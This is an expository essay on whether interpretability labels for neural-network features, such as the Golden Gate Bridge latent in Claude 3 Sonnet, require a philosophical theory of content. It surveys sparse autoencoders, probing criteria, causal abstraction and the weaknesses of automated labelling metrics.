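# Do interpretability claims about what features "represent" need a philosophical theory of content?

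## What it means to say that a feature represents something

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Much of the work consists of labeling parts of the network, as in "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" or "the truth direction". Such a label looks like a claim that the part represents something, as a map represents a territory or a word represents a thing. Philosophers of mind have studied representation for decades, mostly in humans and animals. Their term "theory of content" means an account of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another, such as cats rather than cat-shaped things. Some philosophers hold that interpretability labels presuppose such an account. Many practitioners treat the labels as shorthand for when a part of the network is active and how changing it affects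 the output, both of which they can measure.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known label dates from May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took apart the internal states of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens, and at each internal stage it computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are its activations, and mathematically each list is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The team collected such vectors from the middle of the model and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that has to rebuild each vector x from a few active units out of a very large set:

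x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction in the model's activation space, and each f is zero or positive and gives the strength of its direction on the current input. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the f values, which drives most of them to zero. A latent is one unit together with its direction. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of its latents were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

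The inputs that most strongly activate one of the live latents are nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The latent also fires on the opening of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in other languages, and on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Removing, replacing or amplifying an activation and observing the effect is called an intervention.

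Below its peak activation, the latent also responds weakly to similar bridges and to other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. Activation strength might encode the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or the bridge might be the central case of a wider category. The SAE might also have separated the directions badly, or the label might be slightly wrong. These explanations differ on what the latent represents. A weak response to another landmark is a tentative false alarm if strength encodes confidence, but correct if the latent represents a wider category, and a record of when the latent fires is consistent with both.

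A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property off a network's activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. Probes could recover which tiles lay on which squares, and when researchers edited the activations so that a black tile read as white, the network chose moves that suited the edited board. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift.

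### Vehicle and content

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Iwan Williams (2024) traces much of the confusion about features to machine-learning papers, which often blur a distinction that philosophers routinely draw between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a paper map, the lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the vehicle is a direction in activation space and the content, if the label is right, is the bridge.

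"Feature" can mean either a part of the network or what that part represents. Williams quotes an influential 2020 paper on circuits by Olah and colleagues, which treats features as parts of the network when it says that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors". Elsewhere in the same paper, a feature is something the network detects in an image. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's short public statement about the bridge latent, uses both meanings within two sentences, describing the discovery first as "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" and then as a "specific combination of neurons".

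The ambiguity persists in recent work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a vehicle, a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects that concept's expression. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "feature" for a content, which can be any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) requires less of a feature than Barez and colleagues do. It defines a feature as just a subspace and treats whether that subspace means anything as a separate empirical question.

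Williams cares about content for a practical reason: whether an image classifier represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content, and evidence about which layer or neuron is involved will not settle it. One reader of his essay replied that this ambiguity may be less serious than the difficulty of distinguishing items that researchers find through the local statistics of activations from items that they find through their effect on the whole computation. The point applies directly to SAEs, whose training objective rewards sparse reconstruction and does not account for how the rest of the model uses a direction.

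Even once we know which part of the model is the vehicle of content, its label may not show what kind of content it has, if any. Chalmers notes that the interpretable units in Claude 3 Sonnet include one for sycophancy. A system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery, so that unit may correspond to a behavioural disposition without representing anything. Other units might represent a whole proposition, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or an attitude, such as uncertainty.

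### Which internal items are the vehicles?

Early work on image networks labelled single neurons. Many neurons responded to several unrelated things, so researchers moved to directions that cut across many neurons. SAE latents are one way of picking such directions, and they differ from individual neurons. For 82% of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled from their smallest SAE, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. "Feature" may also mean a node in a circuit, identified by its place in a computation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice among such objects as a hypothesis to test, because researchers tend to assume that a phenomenon is organized at whatever level their method gave good results.

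The most influential proposal about the general form of a vehicle is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022, stating that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues count 5 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Barez and colleagues formulate the hypothesis in terms of a direction φ for a concept. Projecting an activation vector onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting a multiple of φ moves the model's behaviour towards or away from the concept. The hypothesis has a strong version, on which every concept a network uses takes this form, and a weak version, on which some do. An SAE can look for more directions than the space has dimensions because a network may pack in many directions that are only nearly perpendicular,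 an idea known as superposition.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store every feature as a linear direction, is false. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a counterexample in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state. The networks were trained to memorise up to nine random symbols and repeat them. If a network stored each position in its own linear subspace, transplanting that subspace from one run to another should transplant the symbol. In networks with 48 or 64 units, this almost never worked. An intervention that assumed a different code, in which each position has its own order of magnitude, worked 83% and 87% of the time. The paper calls these codes onions, because the symbols lie in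 layers of different size and any straight direction cuts through several layers. Networks with 512 or more units did have linear subspaces, although the onion intervention worked on them too. Because the experiment used tiny networks on a toy task, it is weak evidence about how large language models store most features.

Language models provide a different kind of exception. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles, which need at least two dimensions. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to count forward through days or months, and that position on the circles varies continuously with time.

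That last claim has not held up well. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday circle in equal steps, starting from an early layer. The model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed abruptly between days. Clock times in the prompt shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, while moving along a direction off the circle changed it by one or two hours. The seven days still sit in calendar order around a ring, but the evidence now supports reading the ring as representing seven separate days, with no times of day between them.

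So a vehicle's shape does not determine its content. To decide whether the arcs between days mean anything, Gupta and colleagues asked whether natural inputs ever produce activations there and whether those activations affect behaviour as an intermediate value should. Together, these questions form a criterion for ascribing content, which the researchers applied without a general theory of content.

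Unlike the strong version of the hypothesis, the weak version seems hard to refute. Lee and colleagues point out that success with one concept in one model doesn't show that the hypothesis holds for other concepts or models. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. The Othello network shows how much the result can depend on the definition. Linear probes trained to distinguish black tiles from white ones scored between 62% and 75%, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's tiles from the opponent's reached 99%. A researcher who assumed that the network represented colour would have concluded that its code was non-linear. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right. It follows that a feature cannot be defined as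 a direction, even though many vehicles are directions.

### Splitting, seeds and the one true decomposition

Even where directions are the right sort of vehicle, training an SAE does not determine which directions to count. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same activations. The smallest, with about one million latents, had one for San Francisco. In its place, the four-million SAE had two latents and the 34-million SAE had eleven, each more specific. This is called feature splitting, and the number of parts depends on the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses. Size also limits coverage. The model could name every London borough, yet the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Information may still be present without its own latent, because latents can combine. For example, one for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York State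 would together pick out New York City. A catalogue of single latents would omit content that belongs to such a combination.

The latents a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend partly on its random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in those values. Two such SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, and many of the unshared ones were easy to interpret. So the fact that a latent is easy to interpret doesn't show that another training run would find it.

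Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later found more agreement between runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the small model GPT-2 and found that a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Model size may explain part of the gap from the earlier figure, since Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement on smaller models. Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to track surface details such as word fragments. Although these latents did not recur reliably as individuals, the subspaces they jointly spanned reappeared from run to run.

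Many researchers take splitting and instability as signs that the true set of features is still to be found. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that there is one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level, and the right choice depends on what they want to explain. On this view, called explanatory pluralism, one San Francisco latent and eleven finer ones can both be legitimate, and researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

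The reply works well for splitting, where the rival descriptions differ in how fine-grained they are. It works less well for disagreement between seeds, where two SAEs of the same size divide the same region differently and nobody's purposes favour either division. This instability doesn't show that there is no correct answer, because SAEs can miss one that exists. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with known underlying features, and their SAEs recovered the subspace of some of these features but missed the individual directions. When labelling, it is safer to attribute content to whatever recurs across SAEs, which is sometimes a latent and sometimes only a subspace.

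### Three claims about what interpretability needs

The claim that interpretability needs a theory of content can mean at least three things, and arguments for one are often presented as support for another.

- Interpretability needs philosophers' distinctions, such as those between vehicle and content or between a proposition and an attitude towards it.
- Interpretability needs explicit tests for ascribing content to a vehicle.
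- Interpretability needs a settled theory of content.

One survey from 2026 uses the field's central term for vehicles and another uses it for content, which is already a strong reason to draw the distinctions. But someone can adopt all of this vocabulary without deciding what gives a vehicle its content.

Philosophical theories of content can supply explicit tests of what a feature represents. Williams and colleagues cite work by Jacqueline Harding, who turned criteria from these theories into advice on choosing probes and interventions. Other tests can come from the statistics of cause and effect, which is where Joshi and colleagues mainly get theirs. They want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions would reveal it and which rival hypotheses the evidence does not rule out.

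A settled theory of content would have to specify whether the content of any vehicle depends on the inputs that activate it, the behaviour it produces, its training history, its relations to other vehicles or some structural match with the world. Philosophers have defended versions of most of these answers but have not agreed on one. If interpretability needed that agreement, every feature label now in use would be provisional until philosophers reached it. Williams and colleagues recommend theories of content only as a resource for improving experiments, and disputed theories can still be useful for that.

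## The case that interpretability needs a theory of content

The argument starts from how researchers use feature labels. Someone who labels a latent "the Golden Gate Bridge" usually wants to explain something Claude 3 Sonnet wrote by claiming that an internal state stood for the bridge. Williams and colleagues call such explanations representational. They define a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. A representational explanation leaves open what gives the component its content.

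A practitioner might reply that machine-learning papers use "representation" loosely, for almost any intermediate activation. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives an example that suggests this loose sense is not always enough. Harding imagines that BERT, a 2018 language model, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher proposes that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. Nobody can check whether this is true without an account of what it would be for BERT to take a word for a verb. If every activation counts as a representation, the word doesn't help distinguish a mistaken representation from a correct one.

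Williams and colleagues draw a fairly weak conclusion from this, calling philosophy an "ongoing partner" for interpretability. They treat theories of content only as a resource, and one benefit they expect is that different theories suggest different experiments. Some theories tie content to the information an internal state carries. Others tie it to structural correspondence, meaning that relations among internal states mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. For the ring of weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher using the first kind of theory would examine what each position correlates with, while one using the second would examine whether the model uses the order of the days.

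They also answer the objection that interpretability researchers can do the philosophising themselves. They grant that scientists can contribute to philosophical questions about their own field, but argue that doing it well takes training and knowledge of a literature that few machine-learning researchers have read. They add that philosophers are freer to question framing assumptions because they don't have to build the experiments, and that working together lowers the risk of reinventing old ideas. Their most detailed example is research on introspection in language models. Early studies measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. The philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model could produce accurate reports without introspecting, by inferring them from what it had learned about similar systems. He then worked with interpretability researchers on a test of whether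 a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. The example supports the use of philosophical distinctions in interpretability, but the work did not require a theory of content.

### Flies, bees and other bridges

Millière and Buckner (2026) give a stronger argument, based on error, in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. They say that most naturalistic theories of content share two conditions. The information condition requires a vehicle to carry information about what it represents, and the use condition requires the system to use that information in producing its behaviour. Interpretability researchers can already check both, using probes to find information and interventions to test whether the network relies on it.

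Neither condition explains how a representation could be wrong. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's nervous system, and bees occasionally cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is right every time. If the frog snaps at both, its use of the state does not single out flies either. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as a test for any theory of representation.

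The Golden Gate Bridge latent also has a disjunction problem, because it responds weakly to other bridges. Chalmers lists these responses as a sign that such representations are fragile, but if the label is widened to include other bridges, the responses aren't evidence of fragility. The steering experiment favours the narrower label, but it tested extreme activation, whereas the disputed responses are weak.

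The usual remedy is to appeal to function, as teleosemantic theories do, so that content depends on what a vehicle is supposed to respond to. On Millière and Buckner's account, the function can come from a history of selection, through evolution in the frog's case and training in a network's. For some artificial systems, it might come from the designers' intentions instead. Their main example is grammatical number. A model that fails to track whether a subject is singular or plural will predict the wrong verb form, so training favours internal states that track number. A state selected for tracking number is in error when it registers "plural" for a singular subject.

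Millière and Buckner conclude that without such a theory, probes and interventions cannot distinguish a representation from a mere causal mediator, a link in a causal chain that cannot be right or wrong. The pressure in a car's brake line carries information about how hard the driver is pressing the pedal, and the brakes depend on it, but nobody would call the pressure mistaken. A feature could likewise carry information that a probe can decode, and affect the model's output when intervened on, yet still be only a causal mediator.

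Selection does not settle the bridge case as easily as the frog case. Pretraining rewarded Claude for predicting text, and a state that responds weakly to other bridges might help it predict text about them. If so, the weak responses are part of what training selected, and the label is too narrow. The theory at least identifies the relevant fact, the reason training preserved the response, but a list of top-activating inputs does not reveal that reason. Any function of tracking bridges would also have to belong to the matching direction in Claude rather than to the SAE latent, because the SAE's own training selected the latent for reconstructing activations.

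Accounts based on history have an older difficulty too. Philosophers imagine Swampman, a being who comes into existence by chance as a physical duplicate of an ordinary person. *The Concept of Representation in ML* notes that a theory that grounds content solely in evolution struggles to explain how any of Swampman's states could represent anything, because he has no evolutionary past. The equivalent for networks is a file of weights that arose at random but is identical to a trained model's. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both, yet on a strict historical theory only the trained model would have representations. Interpretability researchers may find that hard to accept, since they study weights and activations.

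*The Concept of Representation in ML* favors Nicholas Shea's theory, which relaxes many of the evolutionary commitments and lets learning establish a function. Buckner has instead proposed a forward-looking theory, in which a state represents whatever the system's own error correction would make it a better indicator of over time. That proposal is harder to apply to a deployed model whose weights no longer change.

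Circuits have the same problem as single vehicles. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain a network by finding a simple algorithm whose parts respond to interventions as the network's parts do. One of their algorithms checks whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those answers agree. A network might follow this algorithm almost perfectly but, on one pair of different faces, enter the state it normally enters for matching faces and give the wrong answer. It seems natural to call this state a misrepresentation, but it is not one relative to a second algorithm, which has an exception for that pair and fits the network exactly. As with "fly or bee", calling the state an error requires a reason to prefer the algorithm that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this algorithm may be simpler,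 or that the larger system may tend to correct itself towards it.

### From probing to tests of representation

Harding's proposal grew out of a debate about probes. By the late 2010s, researchers had trained probes to predict many linguistic properties from language models' activations, and critics asked what a probe's success showed. Activations preserve nearly everything about the input, so a powerful enough probe can learn the property on its own. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which give each word a random label so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. If a probe does well on the control task, its success on the linguistic property is not reliable evidence about the model.

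Control tasks still could not show that the network used the information a probe decoded, which may play no part in the output. In 2020, Elazar and colleagues tested for use with amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and checks whether behaviour changes more than it does when a random subspace of the same size is removed. In some cases the information clearly is used. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number impaired a model's subject–verb agreement.

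Harding organises such methods around three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform a task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The first criterion has a neat mathematical form. Let Z be the property, such as singular or plural, and h the activation vector. Their mutual information is

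I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the entropy of Z, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. The expected loss of a probe, measured as cross-entropy, is never smaller than H(Z | h). Subtracting the loss from H(Z) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. A better probe might find more.

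To test use, Harding considers BERT filling in the verb in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", and the hypothesis is that it does so partly by representing the number of each noun. Suppose that a probe for the subject's number gives "singular" a probability of 0.98. The entropy of that prediction is about 0.14 bits, and the maximum for two labels is 1 bit. Harding's ablate intervention changes the activation to raise this entropy. If the hypothesis is right, BERT should give "waves" and "wave" about equal probabilities as the probe's prediction approaches 50–50.

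The kind of change matters as well as its size, so Harding counts only a degradation that fits the property removed. A model that switched from favouring "is" over "are" to favouring "was" over "were" might produce worse output, but it would still be treating the subject as singular.

The intervention must also leave other information alone. The same activation vector may encode the sentence's grammatical structure, which determines that the man, not the children, is waving. An intervention that scrambled this structure could make the two verb forms about equally likely without showing that BERT used number. Harding therefore requires probes for other properties to give nearly the same predictions before and after the intervention. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activation, the ablation also has to work on every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those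 layers. No experiment can check every such probe or every other property, so Harding presents the tests as ideals that real experiments approximate.

Low entropy shows that a probe is confident, but the probe may still be wrong. A prediction of 0.98 for "plural" would also have an entropy of 0.14 bits, so misrepresentation needs a separate test. A "modify" intervention moves the probes' predictions towards a chosen answer while preserving other information. A "correct" intervention is the special case in which the chosen answer is true. If BERT rejected the sentence about waltzes because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, then shifting the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. If the shift makes no difference, that is evidence against the explanation, at least for that part of the network.

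Harding used these standards to criticise a popular technique, iterative null space projection. It trains a linear probe for a property, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats this on the remaining activations until no linear probe succeeds. But a non-linear probe may still recover the property afterwards. Harding's more serious objection is that the removal can damage other properties. If the probes for two properties use overlapping directions, erasing one property changes the predictions for the other, and some overlap is inevitable once there are more properties than dimensions. Superposition would make such overlap normal in a language model. The projection is also stronger than necessary, since it makes the probe completely uncertain when the ablate test requires only that the probe become less certain.

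Williams and colleagues present this criticism as evidence that theories of content can improve experiments. The criticism did improve the standard of evidence, but it is about confounding, and an experimenter with no interest in philosophy could have raised it. The correct intervention draws more on philosophy, because it is the only one of Harding's tests that needs a true answer to compare the vehicle with.

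### Where the standard of correctness comes from

Harding has the researcher stipulate that true answer by specifying a task, a set of inputs, a measure of good performance and the correct label for each input. Harding explicitly presents the three criteria as building blocks that rival theories can adapt, not as a new theory of representation. They do little to explain what makes content determinate.

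For the bridge latent, whether a response counts as an error depends on the stipulated labels. Suppressing a weak response to another famous bridge should improve the model's predictions if the labels are "Golden Gate Bridge" and "anything else", because the response is then an error, but should make them worse if the labels are "famous bridge" and "anything else", because the response is then correct. A researcher could test this and get evidence for one label over the other without a general theory of content. But the experiment doesn't determine what counts as good performance. Next-token prediction is a reasonable measure for a model trained only on that, and here Harding's stipulation would agree with Millière and Buckner's appeal to selection. It is a less obvious choice for a chatbot, whose later training had different objectives. Harding also allows that when two properties always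 occur together in the training data, there may be no fact about which of them a vehicle represents.

Chalmers doubts that misrepresentation belongs on the list with information and use. Those two are principles that might determine what a state represents, while the possibility of error is a check on theories, which fail if they leave no room for it. Millière and Buckner agree, and they treat the correct intervention as a diagnostic that works only after a theory has supplied the standard. Their demand is therefore hard to meet, since philosophers, as Chalmers admits, have nothing close to a complete theory. Accounts based on information do well with perception but worse with abstract concepts such as democracy, and accounts based on use leave much undetermined. Chalmers thinks that partial theories, limited to certain systems, are more realistic and that work on AI may help produce them.

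In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because correct representation should help to explain success and misrepresentation should help to explain failure. Yetman replies that accuracy alone explains neither. A traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that gets everything except the highways wrong. He also objects to tying representation to a task, because a map of Toronto helps its owner get between any two points in the city. He instead requires a representational state to carry information that the system can exploit, and to play a causal role in robust behaviour related to the thing represented.

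The examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together. They don't show that representation can do without a standard of correctness, because the second example depends on the highway driver's map being wrong about the other streets, which assumes such a standard. Yetman's conditions also don't settle what the frog's state represents. The state carries information about flies and about flies-or-bees, and the frog's snapping is related to both, so the conditions allow both contents. Yetman can accept this because he aims to show that language models have representations while staying neutral about what they represent, but anyone who labels a feature has to specify what it represents.

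Some interpretability researchers have already adopted Harding's criteria, with one change. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require all three before an activation pattern counts as a representation, and they keep the principle that whatever can represent must be able to misrepresent. Their change is to the third test. Harding shifts an activation towards the truth and checks whether the output improves, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi copy in an activation that carries information about a property and check whether the model becomes more likely to treat the input as having that property. They describe this as requiring that researchers can causally intervene on representations.

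Harding had already warned about copying activations from one input to another. The method assumes that the network represented the second input correctly, which is part of what a theory of representation should help to establish. Mere causal mediators also pass the revised test. Pressure in a brake line would pass, for example, because raising it slows the car as if the driver had pressed the pedal.

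## The case that activation patterns and causal tests are enough

Many interpretability researchers think they can use feature labels without settling what features represent, just as a mechanic can repair a car's brakes without asking whether the pressure in the brake line represents anything. On this operational view, a label amounts to two predictions, one about when a latent will be active and one about what changing it will do. If either prediction fails, the label is wrong, and further experiments should show how to correct it.

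*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a working definition of this kind from Freiesleben. Part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active on instances of the concept, and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. This definition has an information condition and a use condition but no separate condition for misrepresentation.

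Proponents of the operational view can answer the disjunction problem. If two labels for a latent, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "famous bridges, especially the Golden Gate", imply the same predictions about which inputs activate it and what every intervention does, then no decision about how to monitor or edit the model depends on which label is right. If the predictions differ, researchers can run an experiment to decide between the labels.

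### How labels are made and scored

An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers automate the labelling. A language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A scoring procedure then checks how well the description predicts the latent's activity on other text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three scoring procedures. In simulation, a language model uses the description to predict the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use classification tasks that need less. In detection, the model picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges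 whether those tokens activated the latent. Researchers often summarise the results as the probability that the model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance.

These scores depend only on activations, so a description can score well even if the latent has no effect on the model's behaviour. Steering tests for such an effect. Ronge and colleagues tested a latent in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B with the automatic label "mentions of coffee and related terms". The latent was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the unmodified model wrote about margaritas and mojitos, but with the latent amplified it wrote about coffee. Researchers at Anthropic have also used steering to check automatic labels, which they treated as hypotheses.

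### Representation without a definition

Neuroscientists routinely say that brain areas represent things, mostly without defining representation. The philosopher Robert Cummins called this an "explanatory loan" because he thought someone must eventually say what mental representation is. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, argues that no one owes such an account. He recommends studying what talk of representation does for scientists and ignoring what property it refers to, an approach he calls methodological nominalism.

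According to Richmond, calling something a representation lets scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. His examples include the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical cycles. Researchers describe its gears as representing the sun and moon because the relations between the sun and moon are a good guide to how the gears drive one another. Those relations are just as good a guide whether or not the gears represent anything in a philosopher's sense.

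Richmond treats error in the same practical way. The fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, sometimes responds to other things. A neuroscientist who wants to explain why people are so good at recognising faces can set most of these responses aside as misrepresentations, much as a mineralogist calls some crystals imperfect. If the false alarms reveal something about the mechanism, the neuroscientist can model them too. For Richmond, the dispute over whether the area represents faces or some wider category is about which tasks the area contributes to and which model best explains them.

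On Richmond's account, the bridge latent's weak responses to other bridges would count as errors when we explain how Claude identifies the Golden Gate Bridge, but as part of the normal pattern when we explain how Claude handles landmarks. Richmond admits that his account would be hopeless as a theory of what representation is. It would imply, for example, that a mouse's hippocampus represents any computer program that navigates in a similar way. He offers it only as an account of how explanations work, and it is persuasive for that purpose. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a model has made a mistake by its own standards, because the standard depends partly on what the researcher is trying to explain.

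### A circuit that compares two pairs

Causal abstraction extends the operational view from single labels to whole algorithms. It uses one map, τ, from states of the network to states of a simpler algorithm, and another, ω, from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention i in a chosen set,

τ(result of the network under i) = result of the algorithm under ω(i)

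In other words, the algorithm correctly predicts what each intervention on the network will do.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small hand-built network that follows their algorithm for checking whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces stand in the same relation, matching or differing. The network has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and its first hidden layer is

h = (max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃))

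The first two hidden values are both zero exactly when the first two inputs match, and the last two are both zero exactly when the last two inputs match. Let a be the sum of the first two values and b the sum of the last two. The remaining layers then compute

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of 0 means that the two relations agree, and anything above 0 means that they differ.

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The relations differ because the first pair matches and the last pair doesn't. Copying the last two hidden values from a run on (1, 1, 0, 0), where the last pair matches, into the original run changes the output to 0, meaning that the relations agree. Setting the algorithm's variable "the last two are the same" to true gives the same answer.

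Copying the same values into a run on (0, 1, 0, 1) shows that the two units don't simply push the network towards answering "agree", as that result alone might suggest. In this run the inputs within each pair differ, so the output starts at 0, and the copy raises it to 0.01, meaning "differ". The effect depends on the first pair, as it should if the two units carry the information that the last two inputs are the same.

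Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, the operation it performs. Silencing a brain region can show that it is causally relevant without showing its causal role. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The results differ because sudden silencing also disturbs areas downstream. In language models, later components can partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The size of an effect therefore also depends on the rest of the system. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, then derive which downstream quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

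Their other principles also concern inference from experiments. Researchers should check how far a result depends on the method of measurement, and whether the system uses the information that a probe can decode. After assigning roles to several components, they should test how those roles depend on one another and which parts of the explanation still hold when conditions change, such as in a new training run. A researcher can follow all of this advice without a theory of content.

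But no intervention on the circuit can reveal whether its inputs stand for shapes, faces or anything else. The last two hidden units carry the information that two faces match if the last two inputs stand for faces, or that two voltages match if those inputs stand for voltages. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content and ask only what the states between them represent.

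### When labels fail

Heap and colleagues tested whether high label scores show that a network has learned the concepts in its labels. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. As a control, they replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, so the input carried no information about which token it was. For each SAE, they scored the automatic labels of 100 latents by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

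A network with random weights still passes on information about which word it received, and that can be enough for a good score. One latent from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis lessons, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Its automatic label began "Nouns denoting people who train others". Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but tended to stay lower in random networks. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different words and still had labels that predicted their activity well. Heap and colleagues found this problem with ordinary controls, by comparing trained models with random networks and measuring how many words each latent responds to.

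The tests can also fail to distinguish a good SAE from a poor one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of each SAE's parts at or near their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for probes that predict concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for causal editing, which tests whether changing latents produces precise changes in the model's output.

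The editing result is the biggest problem for the operational view, because interventions are supposed to catch what activation patterns miss. But one of the restricted designs let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room for a lot of learning in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues got better evidence from artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions. Researchers need stronger baselines and better tests to address these failures, and a theory of content would not have supplied either.

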